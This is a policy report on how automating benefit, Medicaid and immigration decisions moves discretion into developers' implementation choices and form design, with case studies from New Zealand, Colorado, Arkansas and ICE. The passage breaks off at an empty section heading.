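# Automating existing decision processes: hidden implementation choices and the loss of human review

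## How organisations automate decisions they already make

Governments, banks, insurers and employers decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a permit or an interview in very large numbers of individual cases. An organisation's decision process consists of the rules, people, forms and steps it uses to make these decisions. The process used to end with a clerk working from a file. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes how under-resourced American agencies have turned to software for this work since about 2000, notably to contain costs. Agencies in other countries have done the same.

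Much of this software applies rules that officials were already applying by hand, and involves no machine learning. For many cases, the change is clerical. But a computer needs exact instructions for every case, and written policies seldom provide them, so the people who build the software supply the missing instructions.

### One claim, decided twice

A legislature might create a payment for people whose income is under 1,000 a month, and let the agency pay people above that limit if refusing them would cause undue hardship. The income limit is a rule, which fixes the answer in advance, while "undue hardship" is a standard, which leaves the answer to judgement. Whoever applies the hardship clause has discretion, which is the power to choose between lawful outcomes after considering the individual case.

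In the older arrangement, policy staff at the agency write a manual explaining the law. A claimant fills in a form and attaches her payslips, and a caseworker, who handles individual cases, reads them. Suppose the claimant earned 1,040 last month because her employer paid some arrears. The caseworker can ring the employer, and may be able to count the arrears towards an earlier month or pay under the hardship clause. If he refuses, he has made an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, reduces or ends something, or imposes a debt or penalty. The claimant can then ask a senior officer for human review, in which a person who can change the outcome examines the case, before or after the decision takes effect.

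When the agency automates the process, the law may not change at all. Policy staff write a specification, the agency buys a system from a vendor, and the vendor's developers write the code. The developer who codes the income limit has to define a month, which could be the calendar month, the last thirty days or four weekly pay periods. The program will not run until someone chooses. If neither the law nor the policy staff settled the point, the developer makes an implementation choice, which is a decision that someone makes while building or configuring software, that affects the outcomes of cases, and that the written policy did not settle.

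The claimant types 1,040 into a web form and gets a refusal within a second. Whether anyone applies the hardship clause depends on the system's design. The form may have no place for it, or the software may pass her case to a caseworker. If he reviews the case and pays her anyway, his replacement of the software's result is called an override. If the agency has kept no caseworker for this purpose, nobody considers her circumstances, and the person who came closest to deciding her claim is a developer who wrote one line of code, possibly years earlier, without seeing her file.

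### Three forms of automation

The example shows only one way of automating decisions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their book on fairness and machine learning.

An organisation can translate existing written rules into code, with no obvious role for machine learning. Benefits agencies do this with eligibility rules, and employers do it when they automatically reject applicants who lack a minimum qualification.

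Sometimes staff have relied on informal judgement, so there are no written rules to translate into code. An organisation can then collect their past decisions and use machine learning to find a formula that reproduces them. Developers build essay-grading software this way, by fitting it to marks that human graders gave.

The remaining form of automation starts from data on outcomes rather than from written rules or past judgements. Analysts search the data for patterns that predict some outcome, such as which borrowers repay, and the organisation bases its decisions on the predictions. This automates the making of the rule, which a loan officer could then apply by hand.

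These forms of automation differ in what counts as a mistake. Reviewers can check coded rules against the law they are supposed to express. They can check a system that imitates past judgements only against those judgements, including the bad ones. A predictive system can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. This report mainly covers coding written rules and imitating human judgement, which both automate decision processes that already exist.

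Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also reject the common defence of automation that human minds are black boxes too. High-stakes decisions about benefits, credit or admissions are usually made by bureaucracies rather than single individuals, and bureaucracies have procedures for giving reasons and correcting individuals' errors. Software that replaces a bureaucracy should therefore be compared with those procedures as well as with the clerk.

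### Where the discretion goes

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that social policy in practice takes shape at the "street level", among the officials who meet the public. Summarising this argument in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) writes that frontline officials determined what welfare became for a particular person by how they allocated attention, leniency and judgement. On this account, the caseworker who moved the arrears to an earlier month was making policy in a small way, and so was a colleague who counted them.

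Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis extended the argument to computers in 2002. They claimed that computerisation moves discretion from the officials who handle cases to the people who design the system. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, describe the result as a shift from street-level to system-level bureaucracy, with discretion encoded in software. The developer who defined "month" exercised discretion in roughly Lipsky's sense, but her single decision applied to everyone.

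Dedyaev points out that a frontline official could soften a rule for one person, whereas softening a rule in software means redesigning the system. This seems right but incomplete, because officials could also harden a rule, and discretion could hurt a claimant who drew a hostile caseworker. Rystrøm and colleagues see traceability as an advantage of hand-coded systems, since somebody wrote each rule down, but they add that thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for any person to follow. An agency can also leave some discretion with frontline staff by letting them override the software, and how much it leaves is a design decision.

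### The case for automating, and how agencies cost it

Automation is most attractive when there are many cases and the facts are simple. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which pays the country's benefits and pensions, automatically grants a heating supplement called the Winter Energy Payment. The ministry's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) estimates that granting it by hand to more than 900,000 people would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. That is roughly thirteen minutes a case, which is a reasonable assumption. The ministry also processed over 400,000 medical certificates for one benefit in a year. Handling that many cases by hand produces backlogs, which can leave people who plainly qualify without money for weeks. Automatic payment also spares people the appointment, which some young Māori mothers have described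 as stressful and stigmatising.

Automation also makes decisions more consistent. Two people with identical circumstances may get different answers because different caseworkers handled their files, or because the same caseworker handled them on different days. Coded rules remove that variation. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept this, but they distinguish inconsistency from a second kind of arbitrariness, where the rule itself lacks a good reason. For example, a coach could pick a running team by the colour of their shoes with perfect consistency. Claims about accuracy also need their own evidence. The Ministry of Social Development's *RIS Introducing mandatory reviews* lists better outcomes from "removing the human element" among its assumptions.

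A business case for automation is usually based on the staff hours it would save, because an agency knows what an hour costs. The same ministry calculated that automating the treatment of child support income saved it from hiring about 150 people. It is much harder to put a price on the harm caseworkers prevent. In the invented example, the accounts show the call to the employer as ten minutes of salary but don't show the wrongful refusal it prevented. Dedyaev makes this point about welfare systems in general, where money saved and violations detected can be reported within a budget cycle but a prevented crisis is difficult to show.

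Automation also creates work and expenses that appear in later years or fall on someone else. Claimants spend time contesting errors, and agencies pay for litigation and repairs. Calo and Citron report that American agencies spent millions on automated benefit systems and then millions more fixing the problems they created. In one of their cases, Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of disabled residents with an algorithm to save money, and its administrators ended up in federal court. Their evidence relies heavily on systems that went badly enough to reach a court, so it cannot show how often automation pays for itself. It does show that a forecast based only on staff hours can be very wrong.

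### New Zealand's 2026 law

Before 2026, New Zealand's social security ministry had clear legal authority to automate only a short list of matters, beginning with child support in 2023. The *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* removed that list in 2026. The ministry may now approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under the provisions it administers, and under assistance programmes that have no basis in legislation.

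The bill is now law. It passed its third reading on 29 May 2026 and received royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's page on the bill (2026). Its general provisions took effect on 1 July, the rules on children turning 18 on 4 September, and those on medical evidence on 30 November.

In the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), Louise Upston, the minister responsible, gave the government's reasons for automating welfare decisions. She said the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them simple, and that manual processing causes duplication and delay. Automation would make decisions more consistent, reduce errors and free case managers to help people into work. She said it would apply only where decisions are "straightforward and do not require discretion". The ministry has also said it does not use generative AI for these decisions.

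Critics objected to both the content of the bill and the way it was passed. The Green Party (2026) argued that a computer cannot tell whether the rules fit a particular case, which is the judgement caseworkers are there to make, and cited Robodebt, Australia's discredited automated debt scheme. The government passed the bill under urgency, a fast-track procedure. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* noted that there were no committee hearings or public submissions, and reported calls for the law to state explicitly what the ministry may automate. The Privacy Commissioner's office also remained concerned that the power was so general. The ministry had already considered listing every automated process in legislation and rejected the idea as burdensome, arguing that it published this information anyway. But in October 2025 the Ministry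 of Social Development (2025) told a member of the public that its website listed two automated processes, although its impact statement described several others.

The safeguards offer real but partial protection. A person must always be available as an alternative to the software, and people keep their rights of review and appeal. The ministry must maintain a published standard covering matters including accuracy, bias and human oversight, and must now consult the Human Rights Commission on it. Under provisions from 2023, staff can override an automated decision only with one more favourable to the claimant.

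Upston's limit on automating discretionary decisions is weaker than it sounds. The general power does not include it, and the ministry's standard, as reproduced in the impact statement, allows these decisions to be automated once the responsible manager has mitigated or accepted the legal risk. The ministry was already doing this. Officials had discretion over whether to review a person's benefit, but the software started a review of whole groups of people every year. Parliament responded by making those reviews compulsory, first in a 2025 Act and then more widely in 2026, which left the ministry no discretion to automate. This is arguably more honest than using software to bypass a discretion, but it means that legislators changed the policy to suit the process.

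The rule on 18-year-olds shows how much can depend on a default, because the only change is in what happens when a caregiver does not answer the ministry's letter. Previously, the software kept the child on the caregiver's benefit until 31 December. Now it removes the child after the birthday unless the caregiver replies and satisfies the ministry that the child is still studying and not financially independent. In the Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), officials estimated the net saving at about NZ$20.5 million over five years and identified this as the only policy in the bill that saves money. According to the impact statement, the change may even take more staff time, because staff must now decide how long each child stays on the benefit. Some of the saving will come from families whose child has left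 school for a job, and some will presumably come from families who missed the letter.

The 2025 Act has already provided a test of compulsory reviews. In September 2026 the ministry published a review of what had gone wrong, reported in the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*. The ministry had wrongly suspended more than 30,000 payments. Over half were Winter Energy Payments to pensioners and veterans, whom officials had forgotten to exempt when preparing the law. Most of the others stopped because claimants returned far more paperwork than the ministry had expected and staff could not check it in time. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the Public Service Association blamed haste and job cuts, and warned that more automation with less oversight would repeat such errors on a larger scale. In the Otago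 Daily Times' *'I accept responsibility'*, Upston accepted responsibility but said the review had not found that a normal committee stage would have caught the omission.

In both failures, the software worked as designed. A staff member first raised the Winter Energy problem on 30 April, and staff and claimants kept raising it for three months. They were told that the system was operating as the legislation intended, an answer the review called "technically correct". Senior leaders did not hear of the problem until 13 August.

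## Turning a written rule into code

When New Zealand wrongly suspended those benefit payments, the software was applying the law as Parliament had passed it. In other cases the law is sound, but developers introduce errors when they translate it into code.

### Which text, and from which date

Developers need to know which text they are coding. A benefit usually rests on a statute, regulations, the agency's manual and perhaps court decisions, and these can disagree. Frontline staff may also have working habits that appear in none of them. In *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 law review article, Citron noted that software might automate such habits even though they had never gone through public rule-making.

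A developer can also take a definition from the wrong part of the law. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Code-ifying the Law* that US federal law defines "child" several dozen times, for instance as a family relationship in inheritance and as an age limit for buying alcohol. Developers who search for the word have to know which definition applies to their program.

A program can encode a rule accurately but use the wrong version of it. When a legislature changes a rule, transitional clauses usually specify which cases stay under the old one. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) checks coded Korean rules on small and medium-sized firms against outside records. In those records, 44 firms lay between the old size ceiling and the 2025 one, and none of them switched status in the report for the 2025 financial year. A program that applied the new ceiling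 too early would have misclassified them. Updates can also come too late. According to Citron, programmers in Colorado were slow to add cost-of-living adjustments to the state's benefits system. Until such an update is made, the software decides cases under the outdated rule.

### One income rule, two programs

Suppose the law behind the invented payment reads: "A person may receive the payment if her income is under 1,000 a month." A claimant earns 230 a week and gets her wages every Friday. One developer takes the rule to be about the money that arrives in a particular month:

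```
income = wages received from the first to the last day of this month
pay if income < 1000, otherwise refuse
```

Another developer takes "1,000 a month" to be a rate, as people do when they talk about a salary, and converts the weekly wage:

```
income = weekly wage × 52 ÷ 12
pay if income < 1000, otherwise refuse
```

The converting program calculates her monthly income as 996.67 and pays her every month. The calendar program counts 920 in a month with four Fridays and pays her, but in a month with five Fridays it counts 1,150 and does not pay her. In 2026, January, May, July and October have five Fridays. If the payment is 200 a month, she gets 2,400 over the year from the converting program and 1,600 from the calendar program.

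Both readings are defensible, and which one is more generous depends on the case. Suppose a casual worker earns 600 in the only week she works that month. The calendar program counts 600 and pays her, but the converting program counts 2,600 for the month and refuses her. A caseworker could use whichever reading made sense for each woman's job, while a program applies the same reading to both unless someone thought of casual workers when writing it.

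The converting program also involves a smaller choice about rounding. Dividing 52 by 12 gives 4.333..., which a developer might shorten to 4.3. A claimant earning 231 a week has a monthly income of 1,001 with the full fraction and 993.30 with 4.3, so the rounding determines the outcome of her claim.

### Conditions, order and missing facts

Suppose the same law grants the payment to people who "are over 65, have a disability or care for a child and have savings under 5,000". The savings limit might apply to everybody, or only to people who care for a child. A lawyer would look for the purpose of the clause. A developer who types the conditions in the order they are written will apply the limit only to carers, perhaps without noticing, because most programming languages group "and" before "or". A disabled man with savings of 20,000 then qualifies, although he would not if the limit applied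 to everybody.

The order of the arithmetic also matters. Suppose the agency ignores 100 of work expenses and a tenth of earnings, and a claimant earns 1,215. If the program subtracts the expenses first and then a tenth of the remainder, she is left with 1,003.50 and does not qualify. If it subtracts the tenth first and then the expenses, she is left with 993.50 and qualifies. The order of the questions can matter even more, because a program that stops at the first disqualifying answer never reaches an exception that comes later.

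The code must also handle facts that the agency does not have yet. If a payslip is missing, a caseworker can leave the file open and ask for it. A program needs an instruction, which could be to treat the blank as zero income, as a failed condition or as a reason to wait. Real systems have erred by refusing benefits too early and by granting them too early. Citron reports that Colorado's system sent refusal notices in cases that were still awaiting verification, while one in Texas granted benefits to people whose citizenship, residency or Social Security number nobody had verified.

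### Fifty-two programmers and one drive

In a study presented at a robotics and law conference at Stanford in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how much programmers differ in coding a rule that seems to need no interpretation, the speed limit. They gave 52 programmers speed readings from an hour-long car commute and a table of speed limits. Each programmer wrote a program to find violations and issue mock tickets.

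The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, and they had two weeks to write their code, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". Another group worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and a further group had the same specification and also heard it explained aloud.

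The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets for this one drive ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a program at the strict end would issue 120 tickets for two minutes of speeding. The speed limit doesn't specify whether an unbroken stretch of speeding is one offence or many, or whether a longer stretch is a worse offence. A police officer with a radar gun rarely has to decide this, because he gets one reading and stops the car.

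The written rule also left out tolerance. Officers usually let drivers exceed the limit by five or ten miles an hour, and some students, particularly in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. Hills also pushed the test car over the limit when the cruise control was set exactly at it, so a strict program would fine a driver who was trying to comply. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) adds that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own code, all but one said no, and the one who said yes did so on condition that she could build in a back door for herself.

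The range probably overstates how much programmers disagree in good faith. The researchers gave the groups different instructions, the students worked without collaborating, and a police force that tested a program that issued 120 tickets for one lapse would presumably reject it. But that decision would rest on a view about tolerance that isn't in the speed limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators wrote laws like this on the unstated assumption that enforcement would be lenient and patchy. Red-light cameras often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, intended to restore some of that leniency. Somebody has to pick the number, and the researchers in the speeding study thought it should be someone with the authority to make rules.

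### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy clause

Escher and colleagues watched fifteen teams work with a harder text. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Each built a web tool from the same excerpt of the US Bankruptcy Code. The excerpt lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud and similar wrongs and family support. Student loans also survive unless repaying them would impose "undue hardship".

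American courts agree that these items are separate kinds of debt and consider each one independently. The tools therefore had to give advice on every kind of debt a user had, and only 2 of the 15 did so correctly.

Many of the errors concerned the order of the rules and how they depended on each other. Some tools stopped once a user reported child support, so she never learned that her student loan might qualify for relief. Several teams thought the text let people escape fraud debts by enrolling in school. One pair agreed that this "doesn't seem right", but thought it was what the statute meant.

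Including a law student did not visibly help teams get the structure right. One of the six mixed teams did so, as did one of the nine teams without a lawyer. The law students made no errors when they discussed the law directly, but much of what they knew was lost when they handed their work to the computer scientists. Their outlines or flowcharts did not show whether the tool should stop or continue after a "yes", and the computer scientists treated these documents as final. When one law student noticed a wrong jump between questions, his partner replied that any problem was in the outline, and the team did not change it. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help with testing.

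In the mixed team that succeeded, by contrast, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked what each program file did, and eventually wrote out the conditions in a form close to code. The study shows that adding a lawyer doesn't guarantee correct software. It had so few teams that one more success in either group would have changed the comparison completely, so it can't be used to estimate how much lawyers help on average.

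The teams also had to handle "undue hardship", the standard used in the invented payment. None of the teams without a lawyer noticed that it was ambiguous. Six of them asked the user whether she would suffer undue hardship. Two borrowed a definition from disability law that was about employers, and one left the exception out, so its tool treated every student loan as permanent.

The mixed teams all saw the ambiguity. Five of the six settled it with strict readings, and the sixth told users to consult a lawyer. Courts use two main tests, depending on the region. The Brunner test requires debtors to prove that they cannot keep up a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. The other test lets judges weigh all the relevant circumstances. Half of the mixed teams coded only Brunner. Many of the law students replaced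 "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, whereas judges have allowed for small pleasures such as television or a pet.

These law students made the rules strict without meaning to be harsh. They believed that a computer needs a clear-cut rule, and the clear-cut rules available to them happened to be strict. Escher and colleagues suggest investigating whether coding a standard generally makes it stricter. The speeding programs are consistent with that, since the students who coded the letter of the law produced more tickets than an officer would have.

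The participants also differed in how much they trusted the tools they had made. The researchers asked whether court clerks without legal training could use the tools to determine the outcome of real cases. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists said yes, but none of the six law students did.

All of this evidence comes from students who worked remotely in a single session of at most five hours. They didn't have to write tests, and they had no project manager or earlier version to improve on. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to non-profits and hackathons, and warn against applying the results to companies that have refined a product for decades. A state agency with a professional contractor should do much better.

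### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Colorado used a professional contractor for the Colorado Benefits Management System, which handled food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other programmes. Citron examined the release notes in which the state recorded its corrections and found that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007.

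Some of these rules added conditions that no legislature had passed. The system refused Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that did not exist in federal or state law. It refused pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". It stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, against state law, and did not count phone bills as a household expense. It also asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appears nowhere in the legal texts or administrative material.

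Other errors favoured claimants. College students received food stamps without working the twenty hours a week that federal law required, and the federal government sought more than $10 million from the state for overpaid food stamps. These errors give no sign that every kind of coding error makes decisions stricter, even if coding tends to make standards stricter.

Citron puts the number of wrong decisions and miscalculated benefits in the hundreds of thousands. A 2006 state audit found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications it sampled and 41% of the Medicaid cases, though some of those errors may have come from staff or paperwork. The contractor had not tested the system for policy errors, and the state had piloted it in a few counties for only twenty days before using it statewide. Corrections were slow, and the cancer rule stayed in place for about two years after a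 newspaper reported it. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system's faults.

Many of these rules contradicted points the law had already settled, so they were not strictly implementation choices. That distinction hardly matters to the woman who lost her Medicaid, and Citron argues that the programmers were in effect making policy either way. She calls Colorado a worst case but adds that subtler distortions elsewhere might be more dangerous, because people have no reason to look for them when a system fails less spectacularly.

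### Is some law safe to code?

A common answer to these failures is to code only determinate law. Escher and colleagues summarise the best-known version of this view, from the legal scholar Harry Surden. Law is determinate to the extent that it leaves the officials who apply it little room to reach different conclusions. A program can reproduce outcomes that are predictable. The standard examples are personal income tax, as law that is safe to code, and judgements of criminal guilt, as decisions that are not.

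Governments largely follow this advice. Rules as Code, a movement to publish law in a form computers can run, consists mostly of pilot projects on topics like benefit eligibility and tax, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language that places each line of code beside the passage of statute it implements.

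The bankruptcy experiment gives this view some support, because teams distorted the vague standard. But 13 of the 15 teams also misrepresented the structure of the bankruptcy clause, a determinate part that courts do not dispute. Many of Colorado's errors concerned income limits, deductible expenses and working hours, which are among the most rule-like parts of law. Telling developers to automate only the clear parts would not have helped the computer scientists in the experiment much, since they did not notice which parts were vague.

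A defender of Surden's view could reply that all this is incompetence, and that the bankruptcy clause had a right answer which better testing would have found. That seems correct. Determinate law has the advantage that a tester can work out the right answer in advance and compare it with the program's output, which makes errors easier to catch if someone is looking for them. The developers of PolicyEngine-US, for example, code American tax rules by hand and can compare their results with those of an older tax calculator called TAXSIM.

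The speed limit is a harder case for the defender. It was determinate when officers enforced it with one reading at a time, but not when a sensor supplied a continuous stream of readings. It had been determinate partly because of the old method of enforcement, which automation replaced. An official who says that a rule is clear may only mean that it has been clear to caseworkers using the evidence they normally see.

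Even tax is less safe to automate than its reputation suggests. Robohub reported that Surden, while moderating the session on the speeding paper, remarked that the tax preparation program TurboTax involves many judgements and design decisions, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question. TurboTax may well be accurate, but few people outside the company have examined the implementation choices its developers made.

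Agencies can also make the law more definite to suit the software. Citron cites an account from Massachusetts, where technology staff talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been hard and expensive to automate. The resulting code may follow the adopted policy exactly, but claimants have lost whatever the more complicated policy would have given them.

### Language models as translators

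Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the code from the legal text. They can also skip the code and decide a case directly from written instructions, called a prompt. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a March 2025 report from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, documents four experiments with food stamp and Medicaid rules, which ranged from asking a chatbot about policy to generating program code.

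When a model translates a rule into code, people still have to settle the same points, but in different places. One is the text the model receives. Someone has to merge a statute's amendments into its text before anyone can code it, and *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* cites a finding that models did this exactly right for German statutes in only half of single steps. Any error in the merged text passes into the code, even if the rest of the translation is flawless.

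The choice of worked examples also affects the code. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes a method in which researchers give a model a few carefully chosen translations in the prompt, and the model then translates other legal provisions into Python code. The examples show the model how to represent an exception or a cross-reference, so whoever chooses them influences the translation of every provision that follows. The paper argues that legal text suits this method because of its formal structure, and that lawyers can inspect and test the code. Lawyers can do this, but in the bankruptcy experiment the law students mostly left testing to their partners.

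The choice of model also matters, and its effect depends on how people use the model. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) compared several set-ups on tax cases. Smaller models trained for reasoning did solidly when they worked out the answer themselves, but solved at most a handful of cases when they had to translate the rules and facts into a logic program without examples. That same set-up was the most successful of all for OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time. An agency that moved its prompt to another model could therefore get very different results. Stronger models have since replaced o3, so the scores are out of date, but an agency still has to choose a model and a set-up.

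A prompt can include wording that has nothing to do with law. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a prompt in which the author asked ChatGPT to translate legal statements into formal logic and told it that "my career depends on it". He ran one session on four statements, with no repeats, so it is unknown whether the plea changed the output. The model, a version from January 2024, at one point relied on a programming interface that did not exist. Current models are far better at writing code, but the lesson about human review is more lasting, because the author overlooked three of the failures until he was preparing the paper.

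His experience is a reason to be careful with results based on people's opinions of the output. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) mentions an earlier study of GPT-4 in which evaluators rated 60% of its structured versions of legislation as equal to or better than manual ones. That is impressive for an old model, but matching manual versions is a modest standard because they can contain errors their makers don't notice, as the bankruptcy tools did. Comparing the coded rules with independent records, as the Korean study does, is a tougher test.

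If an agency has a model write code, the implementation choices are in the code, where someone could find the line that defines a month. There may be no such line if the model instead decides each case from a prompt. If the prompt says only that a claimant qualifies with an income under 1,000 a month, the model might add up the paychecks one claimant received that month but convert the next claimant's weekly wage to a monthly figure. The agency can add a definition of "month" to the prompt, but then the prompt is the specification, and whoever edits it is making the implementation choices.

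A model deciding from a prompt can take into account a claimant's explanation that her employer paid some arrears, which neither of the income programs could do. It can also apply "undue hardship" without anyone replacing the phrase with a poverty line, but then nobody has written down the threshold it applies. An instruction to be careful with public money might raise that threshold for every claimant, and so might a set of worked examples that happen to be mostly refusals. The threshold may also change when the vendor replaces the model with a newer version, even if the agency hasn't changed the prompt.

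## Form fields, menu options and substitute measures

Most decision software accepts only information that fits its form, whereas a claimant could tell a language model that her employer had paid her arrears. If the form for the hypothetical benefit has no box for arrears, the software refuses her claim even if the developers coded the income rule correctly.

Whoever designed that form made an implementation choice without changing the income rule. Designers make similar choices about the menu options staff can choose, the data the software uses, and the score at which a person moves from one category to another.

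### Facts that fit the form

Arkansas uses Medicaid money to pay carers who visit disabled and frail people at home, so they can stay out of nursing homes. Before 2013, a state nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of care to give, up to 48 or 56 a week depending on the programme. The state then gave nurses a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but the nurses still set the hours.

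Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by the lawyers who sued the state, says that in 2016 an algorithm began sorting each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Nurses still asked the questions, but only about 60 of the items affected the sorting. A nurse who noticed something those items didn't cover could no longer add hours for it.

One item asked about foot problems. Calo and Citron recount that an assessor recorded none for a man because he was an amputee, and the system reduced his care. The answer was literally true, and the program may have processed it as its designers intended. When nurses set the hours, an answer like this did little harm, since the nurse could see the man's condition whatever she wrote on the form. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that people can offer only the evidence for which someone has already created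 a field. An assessor could enter a false answer to get the right result, as caseworkers in Colorado did. But she would have to know which answers raised the hours, and according to Legal Aid the nurses did not know how the algorithm worked.

The litigation also uncovered errors in the software. During a federal trial in 2016, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who developed the algorithm, worked through one plaintiff's assessment and got a different result than the state's program had. The state's software vendor had installed a version that did not account for diabetes, which reduced the hours of about 19% of recipients. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours.

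The vendor's president accepted that the cerebral palsy fault was an error, but said he had believed the version without diabetes was the right one. New York also used that version, and Fries called the choice between the versions very marginal. The omission of diabetes was therefore closer to an implementation choice than a bug, though Arkansas officials apparently did not know anyone had made that choice.

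A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32. Seven recipients who sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43%, according to the case summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The state replied that many other people had gained hours, but it gave no figures for the size of either the gains or the cuts, so the net effect is unknown. Legal Aid suspected that the most disabled people had lost the most, because most of the hundred or so people who contacted it had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost 20 to 60% of them. This is weak evidence, since people with large cuts are the most likely to call a lawyer. However, the new system did make high allocations rare. It allowed up to 81 hours a week, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified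 for that many.

Several parties shared responsibility. Fries's research group designed the questionnaire and the sorting, and the vendor picked the version. State officials decided how many hours each group would get, and later admitted in court documents that they had lost the data behind those numbers. Idaho built its own formula for a similar programme, knowing that most of its data was bad. According to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020), the state threw out most of the data and used the rest, after which some people's budgets fell by as much as 42%.

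Arkansas defended its algorithm as more objective than nurses, whose decisions it considered open to favouritism. It was also under pressure from the federal government. The state's Department of Human Services says the federal Medicaid agency approved the programme on the understanding that an "objective tool" would allocate the hours. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal official wrote during the litigation that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Fries, the algorithm's inventor, had by contrast advised the state to let staff adjust the results and to phase in any cuts.

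Calling the algorithm "objective" also overstated what it could do. It gave the same hours whenever nurses entered the same answers, which improved consistency, but nurses still had to judge, for example, whether someone needed "limited" or "extensive" help with eating. Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, found people whose scores differed wildly between assessments although their condition had not changed. Fries said that studies suggest this is rare. Even perfectly consistent scoring would not show whether the state had assigned enough hours to each group.

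In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm until it properly adopted the rule, because the state had not given the public adequate notice of the change. The ruling did not decide how many hours anyone needed. The state moved to a new system in 2019, and De Liban told The Markup that its eligibility assessment removed about 30% of the people who had previously qualified.

### Outcomes that staff can select

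US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. The program weighs facts such as criminal history and employment. It could originally recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release.

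The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, said it made the change to match an executive order against "catch and release", the practice of letting people live in the community until their hearing. An ICE spokesman said officers always make the final decision, according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. Officers therefore formally kept the power to order someone's release.

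In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) tested whether the change made a difference anyway by comparing decisions from shortly before and after 5 June. The comparison is fair if the people ICE dealt with before and after that date were otherwise alike. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

Officers' earlier decisions help explain this. Before the change, they overrode well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of the recommendations to detain, so a person recommended for detention had almost no chance of going home. After the change, the program recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers followed it nearly as often as before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the recommendation.

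The fall in releases cannot be attributed entirely to the missing menu option. ICE also changed the program so that it referred two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the changed recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores. A 2015 government report found that by December 2013 the program recommended release only 0.6% of the time. ICE used many versions of the program, so the figure may have been different by 2017. If it was still that low, removing the option could not have halved releases on its own, and the drop in referrals must have caused most of the fall.

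Officers had also started to reject more of the program's release recommendations in February 2017, a few months before ICE changed the software, so the change partly brought the software into line with what officers were already doing. But Hausman's comparison isolates a sudden further drop in releases in June, which a gradual change in officers' attitudes would not explain.

The effect of a missing option probably depends on who reads the recommendation. Criminal court judges depart from risk tools much more freely than ICE officers do. In one study that Hausman cites, judges overrode 57% of recommendations to divert a defendant and 27% of recommendations against it. ICE officers almost never released anyone the program recommended detaining, and Hausman suggests this may be because they answer to supervisors and lack independence.

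ICE had already removed a bond option from the menu in 2015, according to records that civil liberties lawyers obtained and The Intercept (2020) reported, although the ICE spokesman later said that the program could still make recommendations on bond eligibility. The 2017 change required no written ban on release, but ICE has also restricted releases by memo. In July 2025 it directed that people who entered the country unlawfully "may not be released from ICE custody", according to the Washington Examiner's *ICE revokes bond hearings for immigrants fighting deportation*.

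### Reasons that staff can record

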